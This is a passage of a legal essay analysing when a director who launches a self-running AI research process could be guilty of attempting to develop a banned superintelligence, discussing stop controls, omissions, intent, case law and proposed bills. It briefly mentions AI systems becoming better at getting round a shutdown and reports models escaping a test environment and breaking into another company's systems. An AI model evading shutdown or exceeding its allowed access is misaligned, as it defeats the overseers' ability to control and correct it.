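A bomb's mechanism is also known in advance. Holmes wrote of forces that bring about the crime "in the expected course of events", and a burning candle does reach the turpentine. By the director's own estimate, the expected result of launching the process is that no superintelligence appears. The process has to search for a design that nobody yet knows, and it may not find one. A closer comparison is a scientist who infects animal after animal with a virus in the hope that a deadlier strain will evolve. If the law forbade creating such a strain, the scientist could be guilty of attempting it without knowing which mutations would be needed. But the charge would depend on the scientist's hope, whereas someone who sets a working bomb in a crowded station can hardly deny expecting deaths.

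Unlike a time bomb, a launched process has no set time. Makwana's script had a date in it, so Fannie Mae could know how long it had to act. The director expects the process to take 6 to 12 months, which gives other people much more opportunity to become involved. Staff have to keep the power and cooling on and replace failed chips, while a bomb needs no upkeep. *Stonehouse* suggests that the launch is still the director's last act if the people giving this routine help do not know the plan. If staff know what the process is for and keep it running anyway, they may be committing offences of their own, and the defence can argue that the director was relying on willing accomplices, as Peaslee tried to do.

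A launch is also much weaker evidence of intent than a bomb. Nobody has an innocent reason to hide a timer and explosives in an office building. But if a law banned only superintelligence, many companies could lawfully run automated research, and their launch commands might look almost identical to the director's. *Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts* describes the objectivists' fear that attempt law may punish people for little more than bad thoughts. That fear is more reasonable here than in a bombing case, because two directors could give the same command, one hoping for a superintelligence and the other for a better coding assistant, and only the first would be guilty of attempt.

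## Does it matter that the developers could still stop the process?

The director can undo the launch for three months, because the company's stop control works until 1 June. Somebody who lights a fuse and stays beside it with a bucket of water seems less like a bomber than one who lights it and leaves. The defence will argue that there was no attempt before 1 June, since the director could still choose the outcome. The prosecution can respond that the director could have stopped the process on any of those days and chose to leave it running.

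### When the risk leaves the actor's control

The defence can draw on the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, who think most legal systems punish people too early. Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2012), in *The Locus of Culpability*, a chapter of their book *Crime and Culpability*, argue that a person becomes culpable only by unleashing an unjustifiable risk of harm that he or she no longer completely controls. Simons, in a review of the book, *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, explains that complete control depends on what the person believes. A gunman who has not yet pulled the trigger still has complete control if he believes there is no chance of harm unless he decides to fire. Someone who lights a long fuse becomes culpable when it has burned too close to the bomb for her to put it out.

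Lippke's *Attempts and Renunciations* summarises several reasons Alexander and Ferzan give for waiting so long. People change their minds up to the last moment. Most criminal intentions are conditional on circumstances that may never arise. And the state should punish people for what they have done, but convicting the gunman before he fires relies on a prediction about what he will do.

On this view, a director who is certain that the stop control will work does nothing culpable on 1 March, and becomes fully culpable when the control lapses on 1 June. In ending A, where police halt the process on 1 May, the director would not have committed an attempt. Lippke doubts that the theory could support attempt charges against anyone the authorities interrupt before the last act.

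Few directors could honestly claim that much certainty. Alexander and Ferzan accept that a man carrying a loaded gun may know he could drop it, and that he is then culpable for that smaller risk. Suppose the director thinks the stop control has a 2% chance of failing when used. Given the 30% chance of a superintelligence, the risk outside the director's control is about 0.6% on 1 March, rising to about 30% on 1 June. The 0.6% figure is probably too low, because a process that is succeeding may also be producing systems that are better at getting round a shutdown.

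Simons objects that people bent on harm often form no specific beliefs about how far they control the risk. This is less of a problem here than in a shooting. An AI company would probably have tested its stop control, and the test reports would show what the director had reason to believe about it.

The theory has more trouble explaining what the director does wrong on 1 June, because the director does nothing that day. The last chance to intervene passes, as it does when a fuse burns down. The director's guilt must lie either in failing to intervene or in the earlier launch. Alexander and Ferzan accept that some omissions deserve punishment, but they find the subject difficult. Their chapter on it in *Reflections on Crime and Culpability* is titled "Omissions and Culpable Riskings: Problems, Problems".

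Their reasons for waiting also apply less well to the director than to the gunman. Nobody gets shot unless the gunman fires, but the process carries on even if the director falls asleep, resigns or dies on 2 March. To convict the director of attempt in May, a court only has to assume that someone who started a process on purpose would have left it alone. That is much safer than assuming that a man with a gun would have fired it.

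### Attempts that begin earlier

The philosopher Gideon Yaffe would say that the director had made an attempt by 1 March at the latest. In *Criminal Attempts* (2014), Yaffe defines a criminal attempt as conduct guided by an intention that commits the person to everything the completed crime involves. His test is whether the person would complete the crime if they had the ability and the opportunity, did not bungle it and did not change their mind. Because the test assumes no change of mind, a director who wants a superintelligence meets it on 1 March whether or not a stop control would still have made a change of mind effective.

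One of Yaffe's examples shows that courts can find an attempt while the accused could still call off the crime. Ronald Decker paid a man he believed was a hitman $5,000 to kill his sister, and said he was completely sure he wanted to go ahead. The man was an undercover police officer. Decker could presumably have cancelled the killing by phone, but California's Supreme Court still treated his conduct as attempted murder.

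Brink (2013), in *First Acts, Last Acts, and Abandonment*, accepts that attempts can begin before the last act but objects that Yaffe treats them as all or nothing. He pictures a criminal plan as a decision tree that ends in the last act. In his view, an attempt is fully complete only at the end of the tree, and how complete it is before then depends on the number and importance of the remaining steps. Ideally, punishment would increase with completeness. Brink would also allow renunciation as a defence, whereas Yaffe would only let it reduce the sentence.

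On Brink's view, how complete the attempt is depends on how the company treats the stop control. If nobody plans to think about the control again, no real step remains after 1 March, and the attempt is complete or nearly so. If the launch plan instead requires the director to review the results on 31 May and decide whether to let the control lapse, an important step remains. Brink says that an attempt can remain substantially incomplete even when only one or two important steps are left. The director would then deserve a lighter sentence in ending A than a director who had launched the process with no plan to review it.

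Lippke defends early liability on more practical grounds. He wants a "buffer zone" around criminal harms, so that the state can call people to account for coming very close to causing them. He accepts that this has a moral drawback, since courts will punish some people who would have pulled back but cannot prove it. He adds that the zone could be wider where the threatened harm is more serious. Legislators who ban superintelligence because they fear a catastrophe would presumably want a wide zone.

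Existing law is much closer to these views than to Alexander and Ferzan's. In the Stormont case, Stone was guilty of attempted murder although he could still have turned back before reaching the debating chamber. The Model Penal Code's rule for complete attempts covers an accused who expects to need no further conduct, and the Code defines conduct to include omissions. The defence could therefore make the technical argument that leaving the stop control alone until 1 June was further conduct needed to produce a superintelligence. But this would achieve little, because the launch would still satisfy the Code's substantial-step rule.

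### The poisoned bottle

German law gives more weight to retained control and uncertainty. Under section 22 of the German Criminal Code, an attempt begins when a person immediately sets about committing the offence as he or she imagines it. This test is hard to apply when the rest of the plan depends on a victim or an intermediary. With an intermediary, the courts generally hold that the attempt begins once the accused has finished influencing the intermediary and let them go, expecting them to act soon. If the accused expects a long delay, or does not know whether or when the intermediary will act, the attempt begins only when the intermediary starts to carry out the offence.

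In 1997 the Federal Court of Justice extended this reasoning to a trap (BGHSt 43, 177). Burglars had broken into a pharmacist's house, eaten and drunk, and stacked some of his belongings in the attic, so they seemed likely to return. Police officers hid in the house to catch them. The pharmacist left a schnapps bottle full of poison in the hall and accepted that a burglar might drink from it and die. He later warned the officers about the bottle. The burglars did not come back, and the court held that he had not yet attempted to kill anybody.

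The court distinguished between two states of mind. If the accused is sure that the victim will appear and do what the plan requires, the attempt begins once the accused has finished his own part. The court's example was a time bomb left in a busy square. If the accused only thinks the victim may appear, the attempt begins when the victim arrives and is about to do what will harm him. The court's example was a bottle of poisoned schnapps thrown away in a forest.

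On a literal reading, the director's 30% estimate makes the launch comparable to the case of the bottle in the forest. There would be no attempt on 1 March, and perhaps none until a system was close to the statutory line. In ending A, with the process at generation 13, the director would probably go free. In ending C, there might never be an attempt, because no system may ever have come close to the line.

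That reading probably takes the decision too far. The pharmacist did not know whether anybody would ever touch the bottle, whereas the director knows that the AI systems will start work within seconds. The director does not know whether the work will succeed, but that kind of doubt does not normally prevent an act from counting as an attempt, as with a gunman who fires from far away. The defence's better argument is that six months or more is a long delay by the standards of the German cases, and the danger that the ban is meant to prevent may still be remote on 1 March.

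The stop control also matters more in Germany than in England or America. The scholar Claus Roxin proposed that an attempt of this kind begins when the danger becomes immediate or when the accused gives up control of events, whichever happens first. Under this test, a wife who poisons her husband's drink and waits at home for him is still preparing, because she can pour the drink away. If she leaves the house, she has begun the attempt. The director is in the same position as the wife at home until 1 June, because the process can still be stopped. After that date nobody can stop it, so on Roxin's view the attempt has begun even if the superintelligence is still three months away.

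### Trying to stop the process and failing

Suppose the director reconsiders on 20 May and orders a halt. The operations team misreads the order and pauses a different process. By the time anyone notices, the stop control has lapsed, and a superintelligence appears on 1 September, as in ending B.

The Australian case *White v Ridley* (1978) suggests that the director is still guilty of the completed offence. White arranged for an airline, which did not know what it was carrying, to take cannabis to Australia. He then tried to have the shipment stopped, but it arrived anyway, and the High Court of Australia upheld his conviction for importing it. Australia's Attorney-General's Department explains that this kind of importation is complete when the unwitting carrier enters Australia with the drug. By then White no longer wanted the cannabis to arrive, but he was still guilty because what he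 had set in motion with a guilty mind was still producing the result.

The judges gave different reasons, and both are relevant to a launch. Justice Gibbs thought that someone who withdraws must also do what he reasonably can to undo the effect of his earlier conduct. Justice Stephen treated the question as one of causation. He concluded that the airline was still acting on White's original instruction, because the request to stop had not taken effect.

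One misread order would not be enough under Justice Gibbs's standard. The director had 12 days to check that the right process had stopped, tell the board what it was for, or have somebody disconnect the power. If all these steps had failed despite real effort, the director would have a better case under Justice Gibbs's reasoning but still a poor one under Justice Stephen's, because the launch command would have gone on operating.

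A director who first tries to stop the process on 2 June has an even weaker claim to have withdrawn. No reasonable step remains that would work, so the attempt shows only regret. The director is also in a worse position than White, who could very probably have stopped his agent, the airline, by telling it about the cannabis. The director chose an agent that might carry on whatever anybody told it, and accepted a date after which it certainly would.

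### Is leaving the process running an act?

If the director had a guilty mind on 1 March, the prosecution does not need to rely on later events. Those events matter if the director forms a guilty mind only after the launch. Suppose the director launches the process honestly expecting a better coding assistant, which the law allows. On 10 May the director reads a report showing that generation 15 is on course for superintelligence, likes the idea, and does nothing. Because the launch was innocent, the prosecution must prove a crime committed between 10 May and 1 June.

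The prosecution could argue that the director was still acting. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a driver stopped his car on a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move it. An assault requires an act, but the court held that the driver's act continued for as long as the car stayed there, so his later intention made it a crime. One judge dissented because the driver had done nothing after the car came to rest. The director's position is similar to the driver's because the process is running on machines that the company controls. The company's staff keep those machines running, so it is easier to argue that the company is still acting than that the director is.

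Under *R v Miller* (1983), courts do not need to stretch the idea of an act. Miller was squatting in a house and fell asleep on a mattress with a lit cigarette. He woke to find the mattress smouldering, moved to the next room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. The Court of Appeal treated everything from lying down with the cigarette to leaving the room as one continuous act. The House of Lords upheld the arson conviction on a simpler ground. Lord Diplock said that a person can be criminally liable for failing to take measures within his power to counteract "a danger that one has oneself created", if he has the necessary state of mind when he fails to act.

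It would have been enough for Miller to call the fire brigade rather than put out the fire himself. Likewise, the director on 10 May could use the stop control or alert someone else who could. A director who knows what is coming and does neither for three weeks is in much the same position as Miller in the next room. If a superintelligence appears in September, the failure to stop the process could support a conviction for the completed offence, provided that "develop" names an achievement. The argument is harder if it names an activity, because failing to halt work does not ordinarily count as doing it.

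After 1 June this reasoning no longer helps the prosecution. If the director first reads the report on 10 June, he or she can no longer prevent the result, and failing to do the impossible is not a crime. The director would therefore have committed no offence by omission, even if the superintelligence arrives in September and he or she is delighted. Alexander and Ferzan would find full culpability on 1 June, the same date on which a new omission can no longer create any. The two positions are compatible because both depend on the last occasion on which the director could still have prevented the result.

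*Miller* might also help a prosecutor whose causation argument has failed. In *R v Evans* (2009), Evans gave heroin to her half-sister, who injected herself and overdosed. Under *Kennedy*, supplying the drug did not cause the death. But the Court of Appeal held that Evans had helped create a danger to her half-sister's life, and upheld her conviction for manslaughter because she had not called for help. So even if a court held that, because of the AI systems' choices, the launch did not cause the result, it could still find that the director had a duty to use the stop control.

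The duty is narrower for people who did not start the process. If the director leaves in April, a successor who inherits the process has not created the danger. But a duty can also come from a person's job. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), a gatekeeper at a railway crossing left the gate open and went to lunch, and a train killed a man on the crossing. The gatekeeper was guilty of manslaughter because his job was to tend the gate. An engineer whose job is to watch the stop control would have a similar duty, but a colleague in marketing would not.

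American law also requires a recognised duty before punishing an omission. Babcock's survey of when courts should punish omissions includes duties based on creating a peril, on relationships and on voluntarily assuming care. Under the Model Penal Code, a person can be guilty by omission only if the offence is defined to include omissions or some other law imposes a duty to act. If a ban doesn't cover failing to stop a process, prosecutors would have to find a duty to stop it in other law.

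In ending A, a guilty mind that forms late has different legal results in England and America. The English statute requires the accused to do "an act", so the director who reads the report on 10 April and decides to let the process run has not committed an attempt, unless a court extends the reasoning in *Fagan*. The Model Penal Code's rule for complete attempts covers a person who "does or omits to do anything" with the purpose of causing the result, so a prosecutor in a state that has adopted that wording could at least bring the charge.

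None of this would matter much under the precursor ban in the Sanders and Casar bill, because possession continues without any further act. Under the Model Penal Code, possession counts as an act if the accused knowingly obtained the thing, or knew of it for long enough that they could have got rid of it. The successor who takes over in April could therefore be guilty of possessing a forbidden system by May, even though they created no danger.

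### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require developers to keep a stop control. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into systems at the AI platform company Hugging Face. These details come from *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a news report on the website of Lieu's office. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it faces the same January deadline as the Sanders and Casar bill.

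The bill would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's operations, cut off users and shut the system down completely. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action, from slowing a model down to shutting it down fully, against systems that might cause catastrophic harm. Companies would also have to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including model weights. Those records could help a prosecutor prove how far the process had got, which is hard in ending A.

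The penalties are civil, up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. If the bill applied to the hypothetical company, letting the stop control lapse on 1 June would itself be a violation. By 1 September the company could owe up to $184 million, even if no superintelligence had appeared.

The bill might not apply. It would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from those systems. A launched process used only inside the company produces no direct revenue, so coverage could depend on whether the company's revenue from other models counts.

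A duty to keep a stop control is also different from a duty to use it. Between March and June, the hypothetical company would comply with the first duty while its process moved steadily towards a superintelligence. The company would have to stop the process only when the department ordered it to, and the department would first have to know that the process existed. A prosecutor could then argue that the order created the legal duty that the Model Penal Code requires for a crime of omission. That argument would be strongest against the company, because the reported duties fall on companies. To convict the director, the prosecutor would have to show that the director also had a duty to carry out the order.

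## What must the developers have intended or believed?

If "develop" names an achievement, an attempt charge in endings A and C depends on what the director wanted or believed on 1 March. Recklessness is generally not enough for attempt, although it may be enough for the completed offence in ending B.

### Trying to do something and risking it

In *Thacker v. Commonwealth*, a 1922 Virginia case, a drunk man passing a family's tent at night said he would shoot out the light inside. One of his bullets narrowly missed a woman in bed. If it had killed her, he could have been guilty of murder, because murder includes some killings that show extreme disregard for life. But the court reversed his conviction for attempted murder, since he had been trying to hit the light.

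English courts take the same view. In *R v Mohan* (1976), a driver accelerated towards a policeman, who got out of the way. The trial judge told the jury that it was enough to convict if the driver realised he was likely to cause injury. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction for attempt because the prosecution had to prove that the driver had decided to cause the injury, so far as it was in his power.

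The Model Penal Code is slightly wider, since it also covers an accused who believes that the result will follow but does not want it. Colorado's Supreme Court went further in *People v. Thomas* (1986), holding that a person can attempt reckless manslaughter by intentionally doing the risky act. Under that reasoning, which few American courts have followed, a prosecutor would need to prove only that the director meant to launch the process and knew of the risk.

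Yaffe defends the usual rule with what he calls the Transfer Principle. Under this principle, if the state may legitimately criminalize some conduct, it may also criminalize attempts at that conduct. Similarly, a father who tells his child not to jump on the sofa has told her not to try. The principle covers only attempts at the forbidden conduct itself, so a ban on superintelligence is no reason to punish someone for trying to build something else.

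The argument for a wider rule is based on danger. Spjut's *When Is an Attempt to Commit an Impossible Crime a Criminal Act?* describes the law of attempt as protecting people from certain acts that risk harm. Two developers who give the same command create the same risk, whatever each wants. One could reply that a developer who wants a superintelligence will relaunch a stalled process, while one who wants something else may not. That difference is a good reason for punishing the first developer more severely, but a weaker one for acquitting the second.

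### Four developers with the same forecast

Suppose research directors at four companies give the same launch command on 1 March, and each puts the chance of a superintelligence at 30%.

- Ames wants a superintelligence.
- Bell wants better computer chips and accepts that the process may produce a superintelligence as well.
- Cole wants the most capable system the law allows, and believes the process will stay below the statutory line.
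- Dunn wants a better coding assistant. She has cancelled the tests that would show where the process is heading, because she would rather not know.

Ames is guilty of attempt in endings A and C. He acts with the purpose of producing a superintelligence even though he thinks he will probably fail, just as people buy lottery tickets in order to win even though they expect to lose.

The charge against Ames depends on his own forecast, so it would not change if experts testified that the true chance was 5% or 60%. In *People v. Dlugash* (1977), a man shot somebody who may already have been dead from another man's bullets. New York's highest court held that the shooter was guilty of attempted murder if he believed the victim was alive. Spjut quotes the court's explanation that, under the Model Penal Code, the standard is "what was in the actor's own mind".

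It would probably not help Ames to say that he wanted a superintelligence only if it proved safe. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that a carjacker who would kill only if the driver resisted still had the intent that the statute required. Under the Model Penal Code, a condition on intent matters only if it removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Ames's condition would not do that if the statute bans every superintelligence, including safe ones.

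Bell is probably not guilty of attempt. The philosopher Antony Duff suggested asking whether the accused would regard the action as a failure if the result did not occur. If the process delivered better chips and no superintelligence, Bell would call it a success. She also does not believe that a superintelligence will follow, since she thinks it more likely that none will. In ending B, however, she could be guilty of the completed offence if the statute covers recklessness, so her liability, like that of the man who shot at the light, depends on luck.

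A developer who wanted better chips would be in a worse position if she thought only a superintelligence could design them. She would then be trying to create one as a means of getting the chips, and purpose includes the means a person chooses. A prosecutor would therefore want to know how she expected the process to improve the chips.

Bell could also become guilty of a different attempt later, that of deploying a superintelligence. Yaffe describes a courier who is certain that the powder he is carrying is cocaine, but who would carry talcum just as willingly for the same pay. Yaffe thinks the law should treat him as attempting to smuggle cocaine. Suppose Bell learns in September that generation 40 is a superintelligence and starts to deploy it on chip design. If police stop her, her indifference to whether it is a superintelligence is no more a defence than the courier's indifference to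 what he carries. If she merely suspected that it was one, Yaffe would allow a charge of attempted deployment only if she was right.

Cole's belief does not protect him from a charge of recklessness. He thinks there is a 70% chance that the process will stay below the line, so he knows of a 30% chance that it will not. An attempt charge would fail, because he neither wants to cross the line nor believes that he will.

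Cole may also have misread the law. Suppose he sets out to build a system that beats humans at most cognitive tasks, but thinks the statute covers only systems that beat them at every task. He is trying to build what the statute forbids. A mistake about the meaning of a criminal statute is usually no defence, so he could be guilty of attempt even though he meant to obey it.

Dunn's decision to cancel the tests resembles wilful blindness, which courts treat as equivalent to knowledge, but it probably does not meet the legal test. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car with marijuana in a secret compartment across the Mexican border. The court held that he could not escape liability by deliberately not finding out what was in it. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, that the person must believe there is a high probability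 that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Dunn's 30% is probably too low to count as a high probability. The doctrine also deals with existing facts, such as what is in the car, and on 1 March the superintelligence does not yet exist.

Dunn is therefore in much the same position as Bell: she is reckless but not guilty of attempt. Wilful blindness would matter more under the precursor ban in the Sanders and Casar bill, because whether a system can already automate AI research is an existing fact. If Dunn thinks her current system probably can, and cancels the test for that reason, a court could treat her as knowing that it can.

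German law separates Bell from Cole more sharply. A person has conditional intent if they recognise that a result is possible and accept it, as Bell did. This is enough for attempt whenever it is enough for the completed offence. Cole would be only negligent if he seriously trusted that the process would stay below the line, and German law has no negligent attempts. A 30% risk would make that trust hard to believe. Bell could still argue that her attempt had not yet begun, as the pharmacist with the poisoned bottle did.

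Reading "develop" as an activity may help the prosecution less than it first appears to. A chemist working on a headache remedy is not developing a poison, even if she knows that her work might yield one. If what people are developing depends on what they are trying to make, Bell is developing chips and Dunn is developing a coding assistant. Prosecutors would have to argue that "develop" also covers work that may produce a superintelligence.

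The Sanders and Casar bill would cover more of these developers because its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that those penalties apply to "certain company decisionmakers" and to individuals outside companies, so a director's rank could matter. The sponsors also say that attempts would be punishable. A court might have to decide whether someone can recklessly attempt to violate the ban, and the usual meaning of "attempt" suggests not.

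### If the chance were 2% or 95%

If each developer had put the chance at 2% instead, Ames would still be guilty of attempt, although a jury might find it harder to believe that he was aiming at something so unlikely. The others would still not be guilty of attempt, and might no longer be reckless either. The Model Penal Code sets no minimum percentage for a substantial risk, so a 2% chance may be enough when the harm is the collapse of an occupied building, though not when it is a dent in a parked car. Prosecutors would have to show why the legislature thought superintelligence dangerous enough for so small a chance to count.

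A small risk can also grow through repetition. A company that launched 200 independent processes, each with a 2% chance of producing a superintelligence, would have about a 98% chance of producing at least one. The company might therefore know that a superintelligence was nearly certain to result, even though each launch was unlikely to produce one. Courts do not usually combine risks in this way. For example, a builder of skyscrapers may know that somebody will probably die over many years of construction, but this knowledge does not make the builder guilty of murder when a death occurs.

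At 95%, Cole could hardly claim to believe that the process would stay below the line. Bell's case is harder. In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), a teenager playing a form of Russian roulette held a revolver containing one bullet to his friend's side and pulled the trigger three times. The friend died. The Pennsylvania court put the chance of that outcome at 60% or more. It upheld the conviction for second-degree murder because of the teenager's reckless disregard for life, not because he had meant to kill. Expecting a result is therefore different from having the purpose of causing it, however likely the result is.

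Bell could still be guilty if she believed that a superintelligence would follow. In ordinary speech, someone who gives an event a 95% chance believes it will happen. But knowledge under the Code requires practical certainty, and the defence would argue that "belief" in the rule on attempts sets the same standard. A 95% chance would then be too low, because nobody would call an aircraft practically certain to arrive if one flight in 20 crashed.

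English law is similarly unclear. In *R v Walker and Hayles* (1990), two men threw another man from a third-floor balcony, and the judge told the jury that it could infer an intent to kill if the men knew that death was highly probable. The Court of Appeal upheld their convictions for attempted murder but preferred the phrase "virtual certainty", which the House of Lords later adopted for murder in *R v Woollin* (1998).

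The table gives the likely outcome of an attempt charge in a state that follows the Model Penal Code.

| Developer | 2% chance | 30% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames, who wants a superintelligence | Guilty, if the jury accepts that this was his aim | Guilty | Guilty |
| Bell, who wants chips | Not guilty | Not guilty | Arguable |
| Cole, who expects to stay below the line | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless he was aiming at a forbidden system | Arguable, because the belief is no longer credible |
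| Dunn, who avoids finding out | Not guilty | Not guilty | Arguable |

Ames is guilty even if the launch has only a 2% chance of producing what the statute forbids, while Bell would probably not be guilty even if hers had a 90% chance. Legislators worried mainly about the danger have good reason to find this unsatisfactory.

### The Morris worm

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991) concerned a program that spread much faster than its author expected. Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He wanted it to spread widely while taking up little of any computer's time, so he designed it to check whether each computer already had a copy, and normally not to copy itself if the answer was yes. Morris feared that programmers would block the worm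 by faking a yes, so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer. He also expected routine shutdowns to clear out old copies.

Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. If it checked a computer that already had a copy 70 times, that computer would receive ten more. He released the worm on 2 November 1988, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

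The statute punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby damages information or prevents its use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that the prosecution had to prove that he intended the damage as well as the access. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed and upheld his conviction. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

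The court relied mainly on how Congress had changed the wording of the offence. The 1984 version used "knowingly" twice, once before the access and once before the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally" and put the word only before the access. Some evidence supported Morris, including a Senate report that described the new offence as aimed at people who intentionally damage data, but the court thought the change in wording outweighed such remarks.

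Other defendants have raised the same argument. Kerr (2003) observes that disputes over the mental element of unauthorised access have arisen mainly where the statute also requires damage. In these disputes, defendants admit the access but deny intending the damage. He cites *United States v. Sablan* (1996), in which another federal appeals court rejected that argument under a later version of the statute. A developer who admits launching the system but denies intending to create a superintelligence would be making a similar argument.

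Congress has since divided the offence into three levels. Intentionally causing damage carries the longest maximum sentence. The maximum is shorter for someone who intentionally gains unauthorised access and recklessly causes damage, and shortest for someone who causes damage through such access without being reckless. Somebody who made Morris's mistake today could still be guilty, but would not automatically face the same maximum as a person who wanted the computers to crash.

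### Attaching intent to the launch alone

A statute could follow the same approach by requiring intent only for the launch. The prosecution would have to prove that the developer meant to start the process and knew that it would run without further human acts. It would not have to prove what the developer hoped for or that 95% amounts to belief. All four developers would satisfy the mental element, and their forecasts would affect only the sentence. Attempt would also be simpler, because the prosecution would only have to prove that someone caught about to enter the command intended the launch.

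The drawback is that the launch may not be wrongful in itself. Morris was breaking into other people's computers, which would have been wrong even if his worm had spread as slowly as he hoped. A developer who starts an automated research run on the company's own machines has not obviously wronged anybody. If such a statute covered every launch that produced a superintelligence, a developer could go to prison despite having good reason to think the process would produce only a coding assistant.

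American courts would probably resist a narrow reading of the mental element based on *Morris*, and a defendant would cite two Supreme Court cases against it. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant owned an unregistered rifle that counted as a machine gun because it could fire automatically, but he said he did not know it could. The Court held that the prosecution had to prove he knew of the feature that brought the rifle under the statute, partly because many people own rifles lawfully and the offence carried up to ten years in prison. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Court read "knowingly" in an identity theft statute as applying to the rest of the offence, including the fact that the false identity number belonged to a real person.

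A statute could avoid much of this difficulty by defining the offence by features a developer can recognise, for example by banning unlicensed launches above a stated scale. The prosecution would then need to prove that the developer knew the launch had those features, but not that the developer expected it to produce a superintelligence.

### Evidence of what a developer believed

Under the existing rules on attempt, prosecutors need evidence of what the director wanted, and the launch command is a good source. If the command stops the process once it meets a chip-design target, that supports Bell's account. If it rewards any gain in general capability and sets no upper limit, a jury could more easily infer that the director wanted a superintelligence. Messages to staff, investors and the board might also show what the director would have counted as success.

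Internal forecasts are better evidence of awareness than of purpose. An email in which Bell estimates the risk at 30% would make it very hard for her to deny knowing about it, but it would also support her claim that she did not expect a superintelligence. Prosecutors would need to show that the director had read the forecast before the launch, because even a 95% estimate by a junior researcher is weak evidence against a director who never saw it.

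Knowledge spread across several employees may be stronger evidence against the company than against any one of them. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what several employees knew. Other courts have been wary of this approach, particularly where an offence requires intent, because there may be no single employee who had that intent.

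Evaluation results from before the launch can show what the director had reason to expect. If three earlier runs had each raised general capability until staff stopped them, Cole would struggle to explain why he thought the fourth would stay below the line. Results from May cannot prove what he believed on 1 March, but they could matter to a charge that he failed to use the stop control. A risk report that listed loss of control as a possible outcome would show that the company had considered the danger. It would be more useful if it also gave the estimated likelihood of that outcome and named who approved the launch anyway.

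Public statements are easier to find but usually prove less. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says that Meta and OpenAI pledged in 2025 to stop development if it exceeded their ability to operate safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. A prosecutor could use these pledges to show that the companies foresaw danger from more capable systems. However, the pledges do not show what anyone expected of a particular launch, and the companies could present them as evidence of care.

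Employees have given more pointed warnings. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, as saying that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe". That is evidence of what Scholz believes. It would help prove that a director was aware of the risk only if the director had heard the warning, and even then the director may have disagreed.

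A jury should give more weight to what a director told the engineers in private, especially if it was bad for business, than to public claims about capability. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Could Face 20 Years In Jail* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its Astra model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI about as capable as a human across most tasks, which is less than the bill as introduced requires for superintelligence. Executives also have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their products can do.

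A rule based on awareness gives companies a reason to avoid creating evidence of what they knew about the risk. They could stop asking staff for probabilities, or have lawyers review forecasts in the hope of keeping them confidential. The doctrine of wilful blindness would not cover every company that did this, because it requires a belief that the fact is highly probable. A director who never estimated the risk might be only negligent, whereas one who asked for a careful forecast and launched anyway could be reckless. Legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring a documented forecast and capability tests before any large automated run, and by punishing developers who skip them.

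## Is the crime complete at the launch or only when superintelligence exists?

A prosecutor who can prove what the director had in mind still has to say when the crime happened. In ending B, the crime could happen on 1 March, when the director gives the launch command, on 1 September, when a system crosses the statutory threshold, or throughout the six months between. The timing matters if the law changes during those months, if prosecutors are slow to bring charges, or if somebody starts helping in July.

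### Two readings of one verb

The philosopher Zeno Vendler distinguished pushing a cart from drawing a circle in *Verbs and Times* (1957). Somebody who stops pushing a cart halfway down the road has still pushed it, but somebody who stops halfway round a circle was drawing one and has not drawn one. "Develop a superintelligence" works like "draw a circle", so a statute that forbids it may be punishing either the activity or its completion.

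The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the UK by the campaign group ControlAI, would make it an offence to intentionally engage in "activities designed to develop" a superintelligence. A director who wants one would therefore commit the offence on 1 March.

The draft also makes the offence a continuing one, so anyone who keeps engaging in the activity commits it again each day. From 1 March to 1 September, that would be 184 days. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which over 184 days would add up to about 2.5% of a year's turnover.

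It is less clear that the director keeps engaging in anything after 1 March. Some crimes continue while the offender is idle, so a man who locks somebody in a cellar and goes on holiday is falsely imprisoning them the whole time he is away. Others, such as bigamy, are complete at once even if their effects last. A bigamist commits the crime only at the wedding. "Engage in activities" suggests that somebody is still doing something, which describes the company, with its daily supply of power and machines, better than the director.

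The Sanders and Casar bill, which bans developing or deploying superintelligence, leaves more room for argument. The sponsors' provision for attempts favours the achievement reading, because an attempt charge would cover little if the full offence began on the first day of work. But a court may be reluctant to hold that nobody has fully broken the ban until a superintelligence exists, when it may be too late to act. That argument is weaker for developers who want a superintelligence, since police can arrest them for attempt. Reckless developers, however, generally cannot be guilty of attempt, so on the achievement reading the ban would not cover them until a superintelligence existed.

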